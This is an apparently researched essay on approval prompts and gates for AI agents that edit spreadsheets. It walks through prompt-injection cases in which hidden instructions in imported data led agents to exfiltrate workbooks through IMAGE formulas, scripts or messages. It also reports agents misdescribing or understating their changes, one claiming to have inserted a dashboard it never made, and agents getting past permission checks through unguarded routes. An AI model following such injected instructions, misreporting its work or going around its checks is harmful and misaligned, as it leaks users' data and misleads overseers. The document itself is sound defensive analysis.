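Spreadsheet programs warned users about external content long before anyone connected an agent to them. Microsoft's *Block or unblock external content in Office documents* describes the threat behind Excel's warnings. Someone sends the user a workbook containing a picture, and when the user opens the file, the request for the picture sends information back to the sender's server. Excel therefore asks by default before it opens a data connection, automatically updates a link to another workbook, or creates a linked data type. A linked data type is a cell connected to an online source, such as a company name that can retrieve the company's share price.

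These defences assume that the danger arrives with the file. An agent can instead write a dangerous formula into a file that the user made and has every reason to trust. In *CellShock*, PromptArmor lists five conditions in which Excel appeared to show no warning:

- the user created the workbook on their own device
- the workbook is marked as trusted
- its location is marked as trusted
- the user has enabled linked data types for the current session
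- the user's settings allow linked data types permanently

The first condition covers much ordinary work, including PromptArmor's test, in which the user started with a blank workbook and copied in the outside data. Microsoft's description of the default suggests that Excel should have shown a prompt when a linked data type was created, which doesn't match the observed behaviour. PromptArmor ran its tests in November 2025, so an administrator should check the current version.

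The last two conditions are a particular problem for analysts, because the setting for linked data types covers the IMAGE function as well as share prices. Microsoft currently supplies the data for linked data types, so an outsider can't choose where a share-price request goes, but an IMAGE formula can send a request to almost any server. An analyst who turns off the warning to keep share prices up to date also turns it off for images.

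Stricter settings help, but some still depend on whether the user clicks one button. STIG Viewer (2026) reproduces a US defence security guide that requires administrators to disable WEBSERVICE and notify the user. If the user then clicks "Enable Content", Excel adds the file to its trusted documents, which is the second condition on PromptArmor's list. Administrators can now prevent some of this because, according to Microsoft's *Manage active content in Office documents*, their policies take precedence over a user's decision to trust a document, which previously overrode them.

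Microsoft has also tried to tighten the default for links between workbooks. Its *External workbook links to blocked file types will be disabled by default* (2025), a July notice to administrators, announced that Excel would stop refreshing links to file types that its security settings already block. Existing links would keep the last value they had loaded, and new ones would show a #BLOCKED error. Microsoft planned to enforce this in autumn 2025 but put the change on hold on 25 November and had not updated the notice again by June 2026. Its support page of the same title still gives October 2025 as the start date.

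Companies can adopt the stricter rule without waiting for the default. IT Magazine's *Microsoft erhöht Sicherheit rund um Office-Apps* reported in January 2026 that Microsoft had included it in a new security baseline, a package of recommended settings for administrators. The baseline also blocks connections that don't use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. Neither measure would stop the kind of formula used against Ramp Sheets if an agent wrote it in Excel. The formula loads a picture, so the rule on links to other workbooks doesn't cover it, and the IMAGE function already requires an HTTPS address, which an attacker can easily set up.

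### The banner in Google Sheets

Google Sheets handles the first outbound formula better. When someone first adds or edits an IMAGE function or one of the four web imports, a banner warns that the file will be able to exchange data with outside parties. According to Google, all such functions in the file stay blocked until an editor clicks "Allow access". Unlike Excel's warnings, the banner appears regardless of where the file came from, so it also protects workbooks the user created.

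One click on the banner allows every function on the list throughout the file, and Google then hides the banner from all the other collaborators. If a team allowed a harmless logo last year, it has therefore already allowed an image formula that an agent writes today. To withdraw consent, an editor has to restore a version of the file from before the banner appeared, enter the formula again to bring the banner back, and then remove the outbound functions.

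A customer of Tiller, which supplies budgeting templates, started a thread called *Warning* on the company's user forum after seeing the banner and failing to find the formulas responsible. The cause was Tiller's own logo, which its templates loaded from an outside address. One participant suggested that Google should list the cells involved. Another was unwilling to allow access without knowing whether their data might go to a third party, and asked whether refusing would break the spreadsheet.

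In *Unresolvable error message*, the user susantillermoney complained that the banner offered only "Learn more" and "Allow access". She hadn't changed any formulas and wanted a way to cancel. Ignoring the banner would have kept the functions blocked, but the interface didn't present that as a choice. After another user pointed her to the thread about the logo, she clicked "Allow access". She was probably right about the logo, but her consent covered any address that a later formula might contact.

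Software can also give this consent for the user, as Poehnelt explains in *Google Sheets API* (2024). Consent given once per file, whether by a person or by software, does not protect against an agent's later edits.

### Asking, blocking, allowlists and inert text

A gate for agents has to check each new outbound formula, whatever the file's history. Asking the user to approve the formula is the most flexible response, but it depends on the user catching a bad one. Blocking the agent from writing any outbound formulas removes that dependence. The user then has to enter any they want by hand, and a manipulated agent has to persuade the user to enter a bad one.

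The agent can also insert the formula as inert text. In Excel, an apostrophe at the start of a cell marks the contents as text, so the formula is visible but sends no data. The user can inspect it and then activate it. Until then, calculations that need the result can't use it, and some show no warning. SUM, for instance, skips text cells in a column, so a total may look complete while several prices are missing. The gate also has to stop the agent from activating the formula, since that would be a new outbound write.

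An allowlist restricts formulas to contacting only the addresses on it. Google (2024) introduced one for administrators in July 2024, citing the risk of data leaving through import functions and Apps Script, the scripting system in Google's office software. Without a list, any address is allowed. Administrators can see which addresses the company's files have contacted over the past six months, add up to 1,000 entries, and apply different lists to different departments. Functions that call an address not on the list return an error.

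An allowlist's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. It also doesn't depend on the agent's own approval settings, which can fail. Dr. Web's *ChatGPT in Google Sheets* reported that ChatGPT's add-on leaked workbooks even with manual approval switched on. But an allowlist protects less when its entries are broad. An entry can cover a single folder or a whole site. If an administrator allowed an entire cloud storage service so that Tiller's logo would load, formulas could also contact files that the service's other customers control. Formulas could also reach addresses outside the allowlist if an allowed site forwards requests to them. Excel's IMAGE function prevents one version of this by refusing addresses that redirect.

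Google offers the control only in certain business and education editions. Its announcement mentions import functions and scripts but not IMAGE, which both spreadsheet attacks described here used, so administrators should test whether their list blocks images from unlisted addresses. The Excel external-content settings that Microsoft describes work by type of connection, not by address, so a company that wants an address list for Excel may have to enforce it on its network. TechRadar's *This 'fascinating' Microsoft Excel security flaw teams up spreadsheets and Copilot Agent* (2026) suggested restricting Office's outbound traffic as a stopgap for a flaw that Microsoft patched in March 2026. A prompt would not have helped there, because the flaw could have made Copilot send data out without any click.

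All of these measures impose costs on people with a legitimate need for outside data. Suppose an analyst asks the agent for a table of 40 live prices from one provider, with a separate formula for each. If a prompt takes 20 seconds to read, as in the previous section, the costs might be roughly these:

| Response to the agent's formulas | Cost to the analyst | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about each formula | 13 minutes | The analyst will probably stop reading |
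| Ask once about all 40 | 20 seconds or a little more | One bad formula could hide among the good ones |
| Block | A minute or more to enter one formula and copy it down | The analyst may paste in a bad formula |
| Insert as inert text | A minute or so to check and activate | Totals may be wrong until then |
| Allowlist | None if the provider is listed, otherwise a wait for the administrator | Ignores what data the request contains |

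Asking once about the batch is clearly better for the analyst than asking 40 times, provided the software checks that all the formulas contact the same provider and differ only in the price they request. If a formula has a different destination or includes other workbook data in its address, the software should ask about it separately or block it.

The gate can also make exceptions for functions whose destination an outsider can't choose. Anthropic's pop-up list made no such exception for the stock-price function STOCKHISTORY. Treating it like WEBSERVICE is simple, but the analyst then has to review requests to a known data service, which leaves less attention for WEBSERVICE, a function that can contact almost any server.

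A company that can maintain an allowlist should first use it as a deny rule, so that no agent can write a formula that contacts an unlisted address. If the user asked for live prices and the company has approved the provider's exact address for that purpose, the gate can let the formulas through with a notice. If the user asked only for a comparison with industry growth, the same formulas should still wait for approval, because an address being approved isn't a reason to send data there.

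## What the approval prompt has to show

An approval gate that stops a dangerous formula can still fail to protect users if they can't tell from the prompt that the formula is dangerous. The first version of Claude for Excel had this problem.

### The Claude for Excel prompt and its redesign

Anthropic's *Claude for Excel*, a help page from the add-in's limited preview in October 2025, told users that they could approve all of Claude's actions, but didn't describe what an approval request would show. On 18 November, during the private beta, PromptArmor recorded one such request in a test that closely resembled its later test of Ramp Sheets, except that the user also asked for a visualisation. The request appeared in a box labelled "Add visualization", with the text "Claude wants to set a cell range".

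In PromptArmor's test, the edit awaiting approval was an image formula in cell A57, and the image's address contained revenue projections, cash flow growth and margins. The approval prompt was accurate, but it described the tool instead of the edit, and the same text would have fitted entering 8% as a growth rate. Most careful users would probably have approved it, because they had asked for a visualisation and the prompt offered one. The image was a single white pixel, so the sheet looked unchanged, but Claude told the user that it had inserted a professional dashboard.

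Anthropic changed the prompt after learning of the attack. When PromptArmor retested the public beta on 24 November, an edit that could cause network traffic triggered a red interstitial warning with the full formula. PromptArmor called this a great step in the right direction, but found that the warning did not always appear and did not always show the whole formula.

PromptArmor suspected that a language model controlled when the warning appeared. If so, a fixed check for outbound functions would be more reliable, because hidden instructions can't influence it. Refusing any formula that the prompt can't display in full would be a simple fix for the second gap.

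Anthropic had meanwhile made Claude Opus 4.5 the default model. It resisted the hidden instructions much better, but the attack still worked on Sonnet 4.5, which remained available to users. Because the new model and the new prompt arrived together, it would be hard to attribute any later fall in successful attacks to the prompt alone.

Anthropic's current documentation advises users to review confirmations carefully, especially in files from outside. Neither it nor the March 2026 version describes what the pop-up displays or mentions the two gaps. An administrator can find out more by running the picture test suggested for Ramp Sheets and comparing the pop-up with the formula that ends up in the cell.

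### Commands and their effects

The same fault is common in coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files. The researchers took 205 from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits with a demonstrated attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact.

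To label the causes, the researchers first analysed 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and they compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed the rest, and refined their definitions as they went. One report could have several causes:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| The agent used a shell command, which the policy on its built-in tools did not cover | 77 |
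| The approval prompt was uninformative | 31 |

Of the incidents and exploits where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved data that nobody could fully recover, and another 29% took the user substantial effort to repair.

These figures don't show how often an uninformative prompt leads to harm, because people rarely report the times when nothing went wrong. The 31 may also be an undercount, since someone who approved a command without understanding it might blame only the agent. The first and third causes are connected, because the researchers conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to approve everything automatically. Better prompts might therefore have prevented some of the 80 cases too.

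An uninformative prompt typically shows a command without its effect. In one of the study's examples, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for both words. The prompt could have shown the effect, a one-word change in one file, in a single line. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. Approving a routine-looking request to run a project's setup script authorises whatever code the script contains.

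Wang and colleagues found 15 agent systems that pause for approval, and most of them request it for individual commands or calls. Claude Code, for example, requests approval for shell commands, and ChatGPT Actions for calls to outside services. This is partly justified for a coding tool, because it often can't predict what a program will do without running it.

A spreadsheet program already tracks which cells depend on which, so for an ordinary edit it can calculate the new figures on a copy before asking for approval. For an outbound formula, the prompt should instead give the destination and state that the result is unknown.

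### How much a fuller prompt helps

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how the amount of information people are given affects their approval decisions. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse requests from an agent that handled email, cloud documents and purchasing. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the approval prompt and judged six harmless and six harmful requests.

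In one scenario, a user allows the agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks normal because the recipient is allowed and the file name is unremarkable. Someone would notice the problem only by tracing the file back to the rows it came from.

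The first prompt gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's actions in chronological order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined the relevant ones to state the consequence, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

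| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. After adjustment, stating the consequence cut harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but this benefit is less certain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. For harms that depended on a chain of steps, stating the consequence did no better than showing the log, with 7 of 30 approved in each group.

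The results also give rough values for q, the chance that a user catches a bad edit: 0.45 with a short description and 0.76 with the consequence stated. For the outbound formula in the earlier example, which had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad and a potential loss of $200,000, the fuller prompt would prevent about $62 more in expected losses each time. The extra 17 seconds of reading would cost about $0.28 at $60 an hour. Users would also refuse about 6% more of the good formulas, which would add roughly $0.30 to the cost if each refusal wastes five minutes.

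For a small edit, a line with the old and new values is enough. If a single input has a 3% chance of being wrong and the mistake would take ten minutes to fix, the fuller prompt saves less than six seconds on average.

Both values of q are probably optimistic. Half of the requests in the study were harmful, a much higher rate than anyone would see in a workbook, and people who rarely see a bad request are likely to pay less attention.

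Extra detail can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 participants, on a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants found the full list of steps tedious and missed small errors. The log recorded the agent's actions but not their effects. One participant read in it that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

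For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the wrong answer. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An approval prompt should therefore put the result of the edit first and the agent's reasoning further down.

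### What a spreadsheet prompt should contain

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people as they oversaw agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied widely. The prompt should therefore show that kind of evidence, so that users don't have to think of the right check.

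The prompt has to show each cell's old and new values so that the reviewer can spot an edit to the wrong cell or by the wrong amount. It also has to show the cell's underlying contents, because replacing a formula with its current value doesn't change the displayed number.

The prompt should show the full text of any formula, because a description such as "adds a chart" can be wrong or incomplete. A user who can't read the formula can still show it to a colleague who can. If the formula contacts an outside address, the prompt should show the whole address on a separate line, including any part stored in another cell, along with any workbook data the formula would send.

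The number of dependent cells shows how far the edit reaches, but a profit forecast and a scratch calculation each add one to the count, so the prompt should also show the old and new values of the most important results. A reasonable default is to show the dependents at the end of the chain, which no other cell depends on, and any the user has marked as important. In the sample workbook, B2 has two dependents, and the one at the end of the chain is next year's profit.

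The prompt also has to help the user judge where the instruction came from. Software can't reliably determine this from the model, but it can quote the user's request and check whether a proposed address or number appears in it. An address that appears only in a downloaded dataset is suspicious.

Hossain and colleagues use a broader method based on ancestry. Whenever an agent writes something new, their software assumes that it may derive from everything the agent read to make it. If L(x) is the set of sources behind an item x, then for a new item z made after reading items z₁ to zₖ,

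L(z) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

This ensures that the software doesn't lose track of a sensitive or untrusted source, but in a workbook it could produce too many warnings. If the agent had read Benchmarks at the start of a task, the software might mark every later edit as possibly derived from outside data, and users would soon learn to ignore the label. Checking specific addresses and numbers against the user's request is narrower but more informative.

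Suppose the sample forecast is about to go to the board, so the gate asks before changing the growth rate. A vague prompt would read "The agent wants to set a cell range." An informative one could contain these lines:

| Line | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Cell | Revenue, B2 ("Growth rate") |
| Before | 5%, typed in |
| After | 8%, typed in |
| Formula | None |
| Other cells that change | 2, including next year's profit: $0.30m to $0.42m |
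| Outside addresses contacted | None |
| Your request | "Bring our growth assumption into line with the industry median" |
| Data the agent read | Benchmarks, C2 to C41 |
| Agent's explanation | 8% is the median of those cells |

The user can now see how the edit changes profit and that the new growth rate is based on downloaded data. The prompt could omit the two lines with nothing to report when the edit is an ordinary number, but it should put them at the top if the agent proposes an outbound formula.

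Approval should apply only to the edit shown in the prompt. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking an action again if its details change after review, and in a live document the surrounding data can change too. If someone changes this year's revenue while the prompt is open, the profit figures in the prompt will be out of date. The software should then recalculate them and request approval again.

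### When one edit changes 5,000 cells

Large edits are harder to present. Suppose the workbook also has a sheet of 5,000 product prices, and the user asks the agent to raise them all by 3%. Reading a complete list of the changes at one second per cell would take 83 minutes. A summary such as "Raise 5,000 prices by 3%" takes a moment to read, but it could hide seven cells where the agent did something else.

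Highlighting the changed cells isn't enough. In an initial study by Sabouri and colleagues, eight people used a spreadsheet agent that highlighted every affected cell. They found the highlighting overwhelming, and half of them said it didn't show how the agent had calculated the values. Clicking into the cells one at a time was impractical.

Sabouri and colleagues compared Pista, their agent that shows the formula behind each step, with a version that applied changes directly and summarised them afterwards. The 16 participants found an average of 2.12 issues per session with Pista and 1.75 with the other version, and completed about half of the subtasks with each.

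This is fairly weak evidence for displaying formulas. Pista also paused between steps, explained them and suggested questions, and only six participants used the formula display. One said they trusted Pista more and so felt less need to check thoroughly, much like the overconfidence Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed.

There are at least three ways to shorten the list. One is to group cells that follow the same pattern. *An approach for the automated risk assessment of structural differences between spreadsheets* (Hunt, 2009) does this with relative formulas, which describe each reference by its position relative to the formula's own cell instead of by its address. If every formula in a column multiplies the two cells to its left, the text differs in each row but the relative formula is the same, so Hunt's method records the column as one block. A number typed over one of the formulas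 breaks the block and stands out.

But Hunt's method puts neighbouring typed values in a single block whatever they contain, so it wouldn't separate a correct new price from an absurd one. The software can instead group typed numbers by how they changed. It could divide each new price by the old one, find that most had risen by 3%, and treat the others as exceptions.

Another approach is to show outliers, such as the largest changes, blank cells that now hold a zero, and numbers that have become text. This is useful when the changes don't follow a single pattern, as when the agent updates 5,000 prices from a supplier's list. But it misses errors that look ordinary. If the agent raised every price by 30% by mistake, none would stand out. Outliers also mean little for data such as bank account numbers, where changing one digit matters as much as changing ten.

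The software can also show a random sample. If the user inspects 50 of the 5,000 cells, the chance of seeing at least one error depends on how many there are:

| Wrong cells out of 5,000 | Chance that a sample of 50 includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 50 | About 40% |
| 500 | More than 99% |

Sampling is therefore good at catching a mistake the agent made throughout but likely to miss an isolated one. The user would have to inspect 4,750 cells to have a 95% chance of seeing a single wrong one. Sampling is also a poor defence against manipulation, because an attacker may need to change only one cell.

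Grouping is the best starting point, provided that every changed cell belongs to exactly one group and the counts add up to the total. For the price rise, the prompt might read:

| Change | Cells | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| Price rises by 3% | 4,993 | Five examples |
| Price changes by another amount | 4 | All |
| Blank cell becomes 0 | 2 | All |
| Number becomes text | 1 | All |
| Total | 5,000 | |

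The user reads 12 cells instead of 5,000, and the table accounts for every cell. If the agent had applied 30% by mistake, the first line would show it. The examples add little protection, but they let the user check that the software has described the pattern correctly. The software should group outbound formulas only after checking that they share an approved destination and differ only in the item they request.

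When there are too many exceptions to list, the software can rank them. Hunt suggests risk levels that users can adjust, such as low for sorting a range and high for turning a number into text. He leaves open whether three low-risk changes should add up to a low, medium or high risk. *Governance of Spreadsheets through Spreadsheet Change Reviews* (2012) describes a similar difficulty when colleagues review each other's changes. If reviewers define a change too finely, they get requests to review trivial ones, and if they define it too broadly, some changes escape review.

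If most cells are exceptions, no summary will be both short and complete. The gate should then prompt the agent to split the task into parts that do follow a pattern. Columns of account numbers or payment details need a full list, however long it is. In every case, the software should keep a complete record behind the summary. *Audit and Change Analysis of Spreadsheets* (2008) gives a simple standard for this record, which should show each cell's old and new values, when it changed, and who changed it.

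### Who should write the summary

The agent could write the summary itself, or the spreadsheet program could compute it from the edit. An agent's version is usually easier to read and can give reasons, but it leaves out a great deal. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing reports with the logs of 5,851 coding sessions and found that the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

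Any summary has to leave things out, so the low share matters less than whether the agent mentions the surprising actions. The reports were no more complete in sessions where a person later had to correct the work. The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done.

Agents also describe changes they haven't made. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) studied 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a written description for reviewers. An automated score flagged 1.7% of the descriptions as clear mismatches with the code, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The real rate may be higher, because the score found only 55% of the mismatches in a human-labelled sample.

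Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions by hand. In 45.4% of them the agent claimed changes it hadn't made, and in 22.0% it understated the scope of its work. Understatement is more dangerous in an approval prompt, because the user authorises more than they realise.

Those errors occurred without anyone trying to deceive the reviewer, and manipulation makes an agent's description even less reliable. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) therefore build the approval text from the pending action itself, following the digital-signing principle "what you see is what you sign".

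In the sample prompt for the growth rate, the spreadsheet program can establish the old and new values, the dependents, and which cells the agent read. Only the last line, which says the agent meant to take a median, depends on the agent's word, so the prompt should present it as the agent's explanation, below the facts. The program can sometimes check the explanation too. Here it could calculate the median of C2 to C41 and warn the user if the answer wasn't 8%.

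Text from the program will be less fluent. It might say "Multiplies 4,993 cells in Prices by 1.03", which doesn't explain why, instead of "Applies your annual price increase". A second language model could turn the facts into smoother prose, but if it read the cells to do so, it would be exposed to the same hidden instructions. Fixed templates avoid this risk. However, anyone with access to the workbook could have written the labels that a template includes, such as "Growth rate", so the prompt should put these labels in quotation marks and identify the cell by its address.

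A computed summary can also be wrong if the program's records are incomplete. The monitoring software that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89% of 120 harmful requests in a separate test. It detected 86% of harms that depended on earlier steps, but this fell to 64% when some events were missing from its records. The software had a separate "unknown" result for cases where it lacked evidence. Similarly, if the program can't trace where a number in a spreadsheet came from, the prompt should show "source unknown" instead of leaving the line out.

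## Routes into the document that the gate does not cover

Even an excellent approval prompt protects a workbook only from the edits that trigger it. If the gate checks only the cell-writing tool, a script can still change the workbook without approval. Complete mediation, a security principle from the 1970s, addresses this by requiring every access to a protected object to be checked for permission.

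"Every" includes occasions that designers tend to forget, such as recovery and maintenance. If an agent restored last week's version of the sample workbook, the growth rate would go back to 5% and the profit forecast would fall, even though the agent had not written to any cell. Under the same principle, remembered approvals are suspect, because a user may have withdrawn permission since the last check.

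### The ways to change one cell

*CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for combining an agent's security controls, uses software to issue permits for protected actions. In one test, the researchers deliberately added a direct path around the permit step, and a protected action went through even though every part of the normal path was still working correctly. A better prompt or a stricter rule on the normal path would not have stopped it. The test did not involve a language model, so it doesn't show how often an agent would find such a path.

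The remedy is to list every interface that can produce the same effect and send them all through a compatible check. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) includes such a list for agents in general, covering files, shell commands, network requests, code repositories, software packages and tasks handed to other agents. A list for the forecast in the sample workbook might look like the one below, where a connector is a link that lets an agent work with another service, such as email or cloud storage.

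| Route | What the agent could do | Why a gate on the cell-writing tool misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Run code that writes 8% to B2 | The call only asks to run code |
| Another add-in | Write 8% with that add-in's own tools | Each add-in has its own settings |
| Connector to cloud storage | Replace the file with an edited copy | No cell-writing call takes place |
| Control of the screen | Type 8% as a person would | The edit looks like the user's |
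| Linked workbook | Change a figure that Revenue imports | The edit happens in another file |
| Message | Email the forecast to someone | Nothing in the workbook changes |

Several of these routes already coexist. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* describes a sidebar that edits the workbook and can use connected apps. It also explains how Codex can edit an open Excel workbook through the add-in while using code and local files.

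A setting for one route doesn't necessarily apply to the others. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), ChatGPT requires confirmation before it writes to an outside service. But the controls on custom connectors in ChatGPT don't directly govern Codex on the command line or in a code editor, and OpenAI tells organisations to manage the two separately.

Permission controls can also differ between modes of the same product. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked the user to approve every action that a permission policy covered. In agent mode, where the model operates a remote browser, they found no way to set a permission policy for that browser. Since Google Sheets runs in a browser, an agent signed in to the user's account could presumably edit a workbook without using any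 spreadsheet tool.

Agents take unguarded routes even when nobody is attacking them. The previous section described reports of shell commands bypassing rules on built-in tools. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in Claude Code's automated check. Across 128 tasks with a clear goal but an unclear permitted scope, the agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 36.8% of them never reached the check because they were edits to files inside the project. When the usual command for a clean-up task was unavailable, agents often edited the underlying files instead, and 92.9% of the clean-up actions that should have been stopped went through.

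Incomplete coverage was only part of the problem. Ji and colleagues found that the system let through 81.0% of all the actions it should have stopped, and 70.3% of those the check had examined. Sending file edits through the same check would therefore still have let most of them through. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, which helps to explain why these rates are so far above the 17% that Anthropic reported for real use. The study also dates from April 2026, before Anthropic made the check a default.

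### ChatGPT for Google Sheets

OpenAI released ChatGPT for Google Sheets as a beta on 22 April 2026 and to all plans on 5 May, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026). The add-on had a setting called "Apply edits automatically". A user who switched it off would reasonably expect to approve the agent's changes before they took effect.

PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* describes a test with that setting turned off. As in the Ramp Sheets case, the user had a confidential financial model and imported a dataset that contained hidden instructions. The agent ran a script from an outside source instead of writing an outbound formula, and no approval prompt appeared. The script sent the financial model to a server standing in for the attacker's. It then followed a link in the stolen data to a budget workbook and continued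 until it had sent 12 workbooks.

PromptArmor found that the same kind of script could also edit workbooks. So even if running a script isn't itself an edit, the setting didn't reliably cover the actions in its name. OpenAI had probably attached the gate to certain tools rather than to changes in the workbook.

The script ran with the permissions the user had already granted the add-on, so Google's access checks allowed it, and a single bad sheet exposed 11 other workbooks in the account. An add-on with access only to the open file could have leaked that file but not the others.

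The stop button had a similar gap. Clicking it did not end a script that had already started, so a user who noticed something odd could stop the chat while the script kept sending out workbooks. A stop button has to stop everything the agent has started. If the software can't interrupt scripts, it should warn the user before asking them to approve one.

PromptArmor emailed OpenAI on 8 May, received an automated reply, followed up twice and published its findings on 25 May. A member of OpenAI's security team then responded in the online discussion of the report, saying that the company's disclosure process had missed it. OpenAI removed the model's ability to generate Apps Script code. It also promised to re-examine the add-on's sandboxing, its use of Google's programming interfaces, and similar features in other OpenAI products.

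Removing the ability, like banning outbound formulas, protects users better than a prompt would, but it also blocks some legitimate automation and leaves the connected apps as a separate route. For one type of connector, OpenAI says that tools meant for the spreadsheet products should be accurately labelled as read-only and non-destructive, and that unlabelled tools may not appear. Leaving out unlabelled tools is a sensible default, but a read-only tool can still leak data. If the agent searches an outside service for "companies with $0.42m profit", the service receives the forecast.

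A reader in the same discussion objected that the user, not the model, had been manipulated. In the demonstration, the user's message told ChatGPT to follow the step-by-step workflow in the imported sheet, and ChatGPT did so. The objection has some force, because an agent told to follow a sheet's instructions is surely more likely to follow bad ones. PromptArmor's written account mentions only a request for help integrating the data, but the demonstration gives little idea of how often the attack would succeed after a vaguer request like that.

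An approval prompt should still have appeared. The user had asked for an update to one financial model, which can't sensibly be read as permission to run outside code or send away a dozen workbooks. People often ask for help with a template that comes with its own instructions, but letting an agent take steps from a document is different from approving every step in advance, especially when the user has just switched off automatic edits.

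### Copilot Cowork and messages to oneself

The gap in ChatGPT for Google Sheets looks like an oversight, whereas the one in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork was an exemption that most people would have thought harmless. Cowork is an agent that can edit Office files, send email and post in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, using the permissions of the person it works for. Microsoft's documentation gave sending email and posting in Teams as examples of sensitive actions that need the user's permission. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May 2026, found that Cowork sent messages to the user's own inbox or Teams account without approval, and that users had no setting to change this.

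The exemption leaves a risk, although it seems reasonable because the user already has access to everything in the message. Email and Teams messages can contain images stored on outside servers, and these carry the same risk as an IMAGE formula once someone displays the message.

In PromptArmor's test, the user had installed a skill, a reusable set of instructions for the agent, without knowing that some of the instructions were hostile. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent sent them a Teams message that leaked download links for their files as soon as they opened it. Anyone with the links could download the files. The attack succeeded in all five trials, which shows that it was practical but is not enough to estimate a success rate for other skills or requests. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, considers preventing this kind of leak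 the biggest challenge in designing agents.

Reviewing the agent's activity afterwards would not have helped, because the log recorded the Teams action but never displayed the message's malicious content, even when the user clicked on the entry. Opening the message completed the transfer, and the user had no reason to think that opening a message from their own assistant needed a decision.

The exemption was based on the message's named recipient, but the data went to the owner of an image server. An exemption is safe only if the action remains harmless after other software has displayed, calculated or forwarded the result. A narrower exemption would have kept most of the convenience by letting Cowork send plain-text messages to the user freely but requiring it to ask about any that contained outside images or links.

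Exemptions for a user's own files need the same scrutiny. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) explains that Cowork automatically loads skills from the user's OneDrive, so anyone who can write to the right folder can leave instructions for later sessions. Cowork also creates and reorganises OneDrive files, so if the gate treated all private files as safe, a manipulated agent might be able to change its future instructions without sending anything to anyone.

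The same guide advises companies to keep approval active for each write action. That is good advice in general, but it couldn't close this gap, because the exempted messages never reached the approval step. Administrators could instead block file downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, which stops the agent from getting the download links. But users then can't download, print or sync those files, or open them in the desktop version of Excel. Changing the exemption would be far less disruptive.

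PromptArmor classed the exemption as a design risk rather than a specific bug, and it reports no reply from Microsoft about it. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a separate flaw that let an attacker run commands in the agent's sandbox. Microsoft fixed that flaw, but the fix doesn't establish that messages to oneself now need approval, so an administrator should test whether they do.

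Notion's gate covered edits, but Notion saved each edit before asking the user to approve it. Notion now lists user approval for "any suspicious links" among its safeguards. This wording exempts links that the software doesn't find suspicious, so the protection depends on how the software decides which links are suspicious. At the time of the attack, Notion already used a language model to scan uploaded documents, and PromptArmor pointed out that hidden instructions could make such a scanner classify a document as safe.

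### Three places to put the gate

A developer can put the rule in the model's instructions, in the tool layer that carries out the agent's calls, or in the document application itself.

| Place | Information available | Main gaps | Who builds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's instructions | The conversation and whatever the agent has read | The model may not follow them | The user, the company or the agent's developer |
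| Tool layer | Each call, its details and the user's request | Effects hidden inside scripts, and other agents | The agent's developer |
| Document application | Each change to the file and the cells that depend on it | The user's request, and actions outside the file | The maker of the spreadsheet program |

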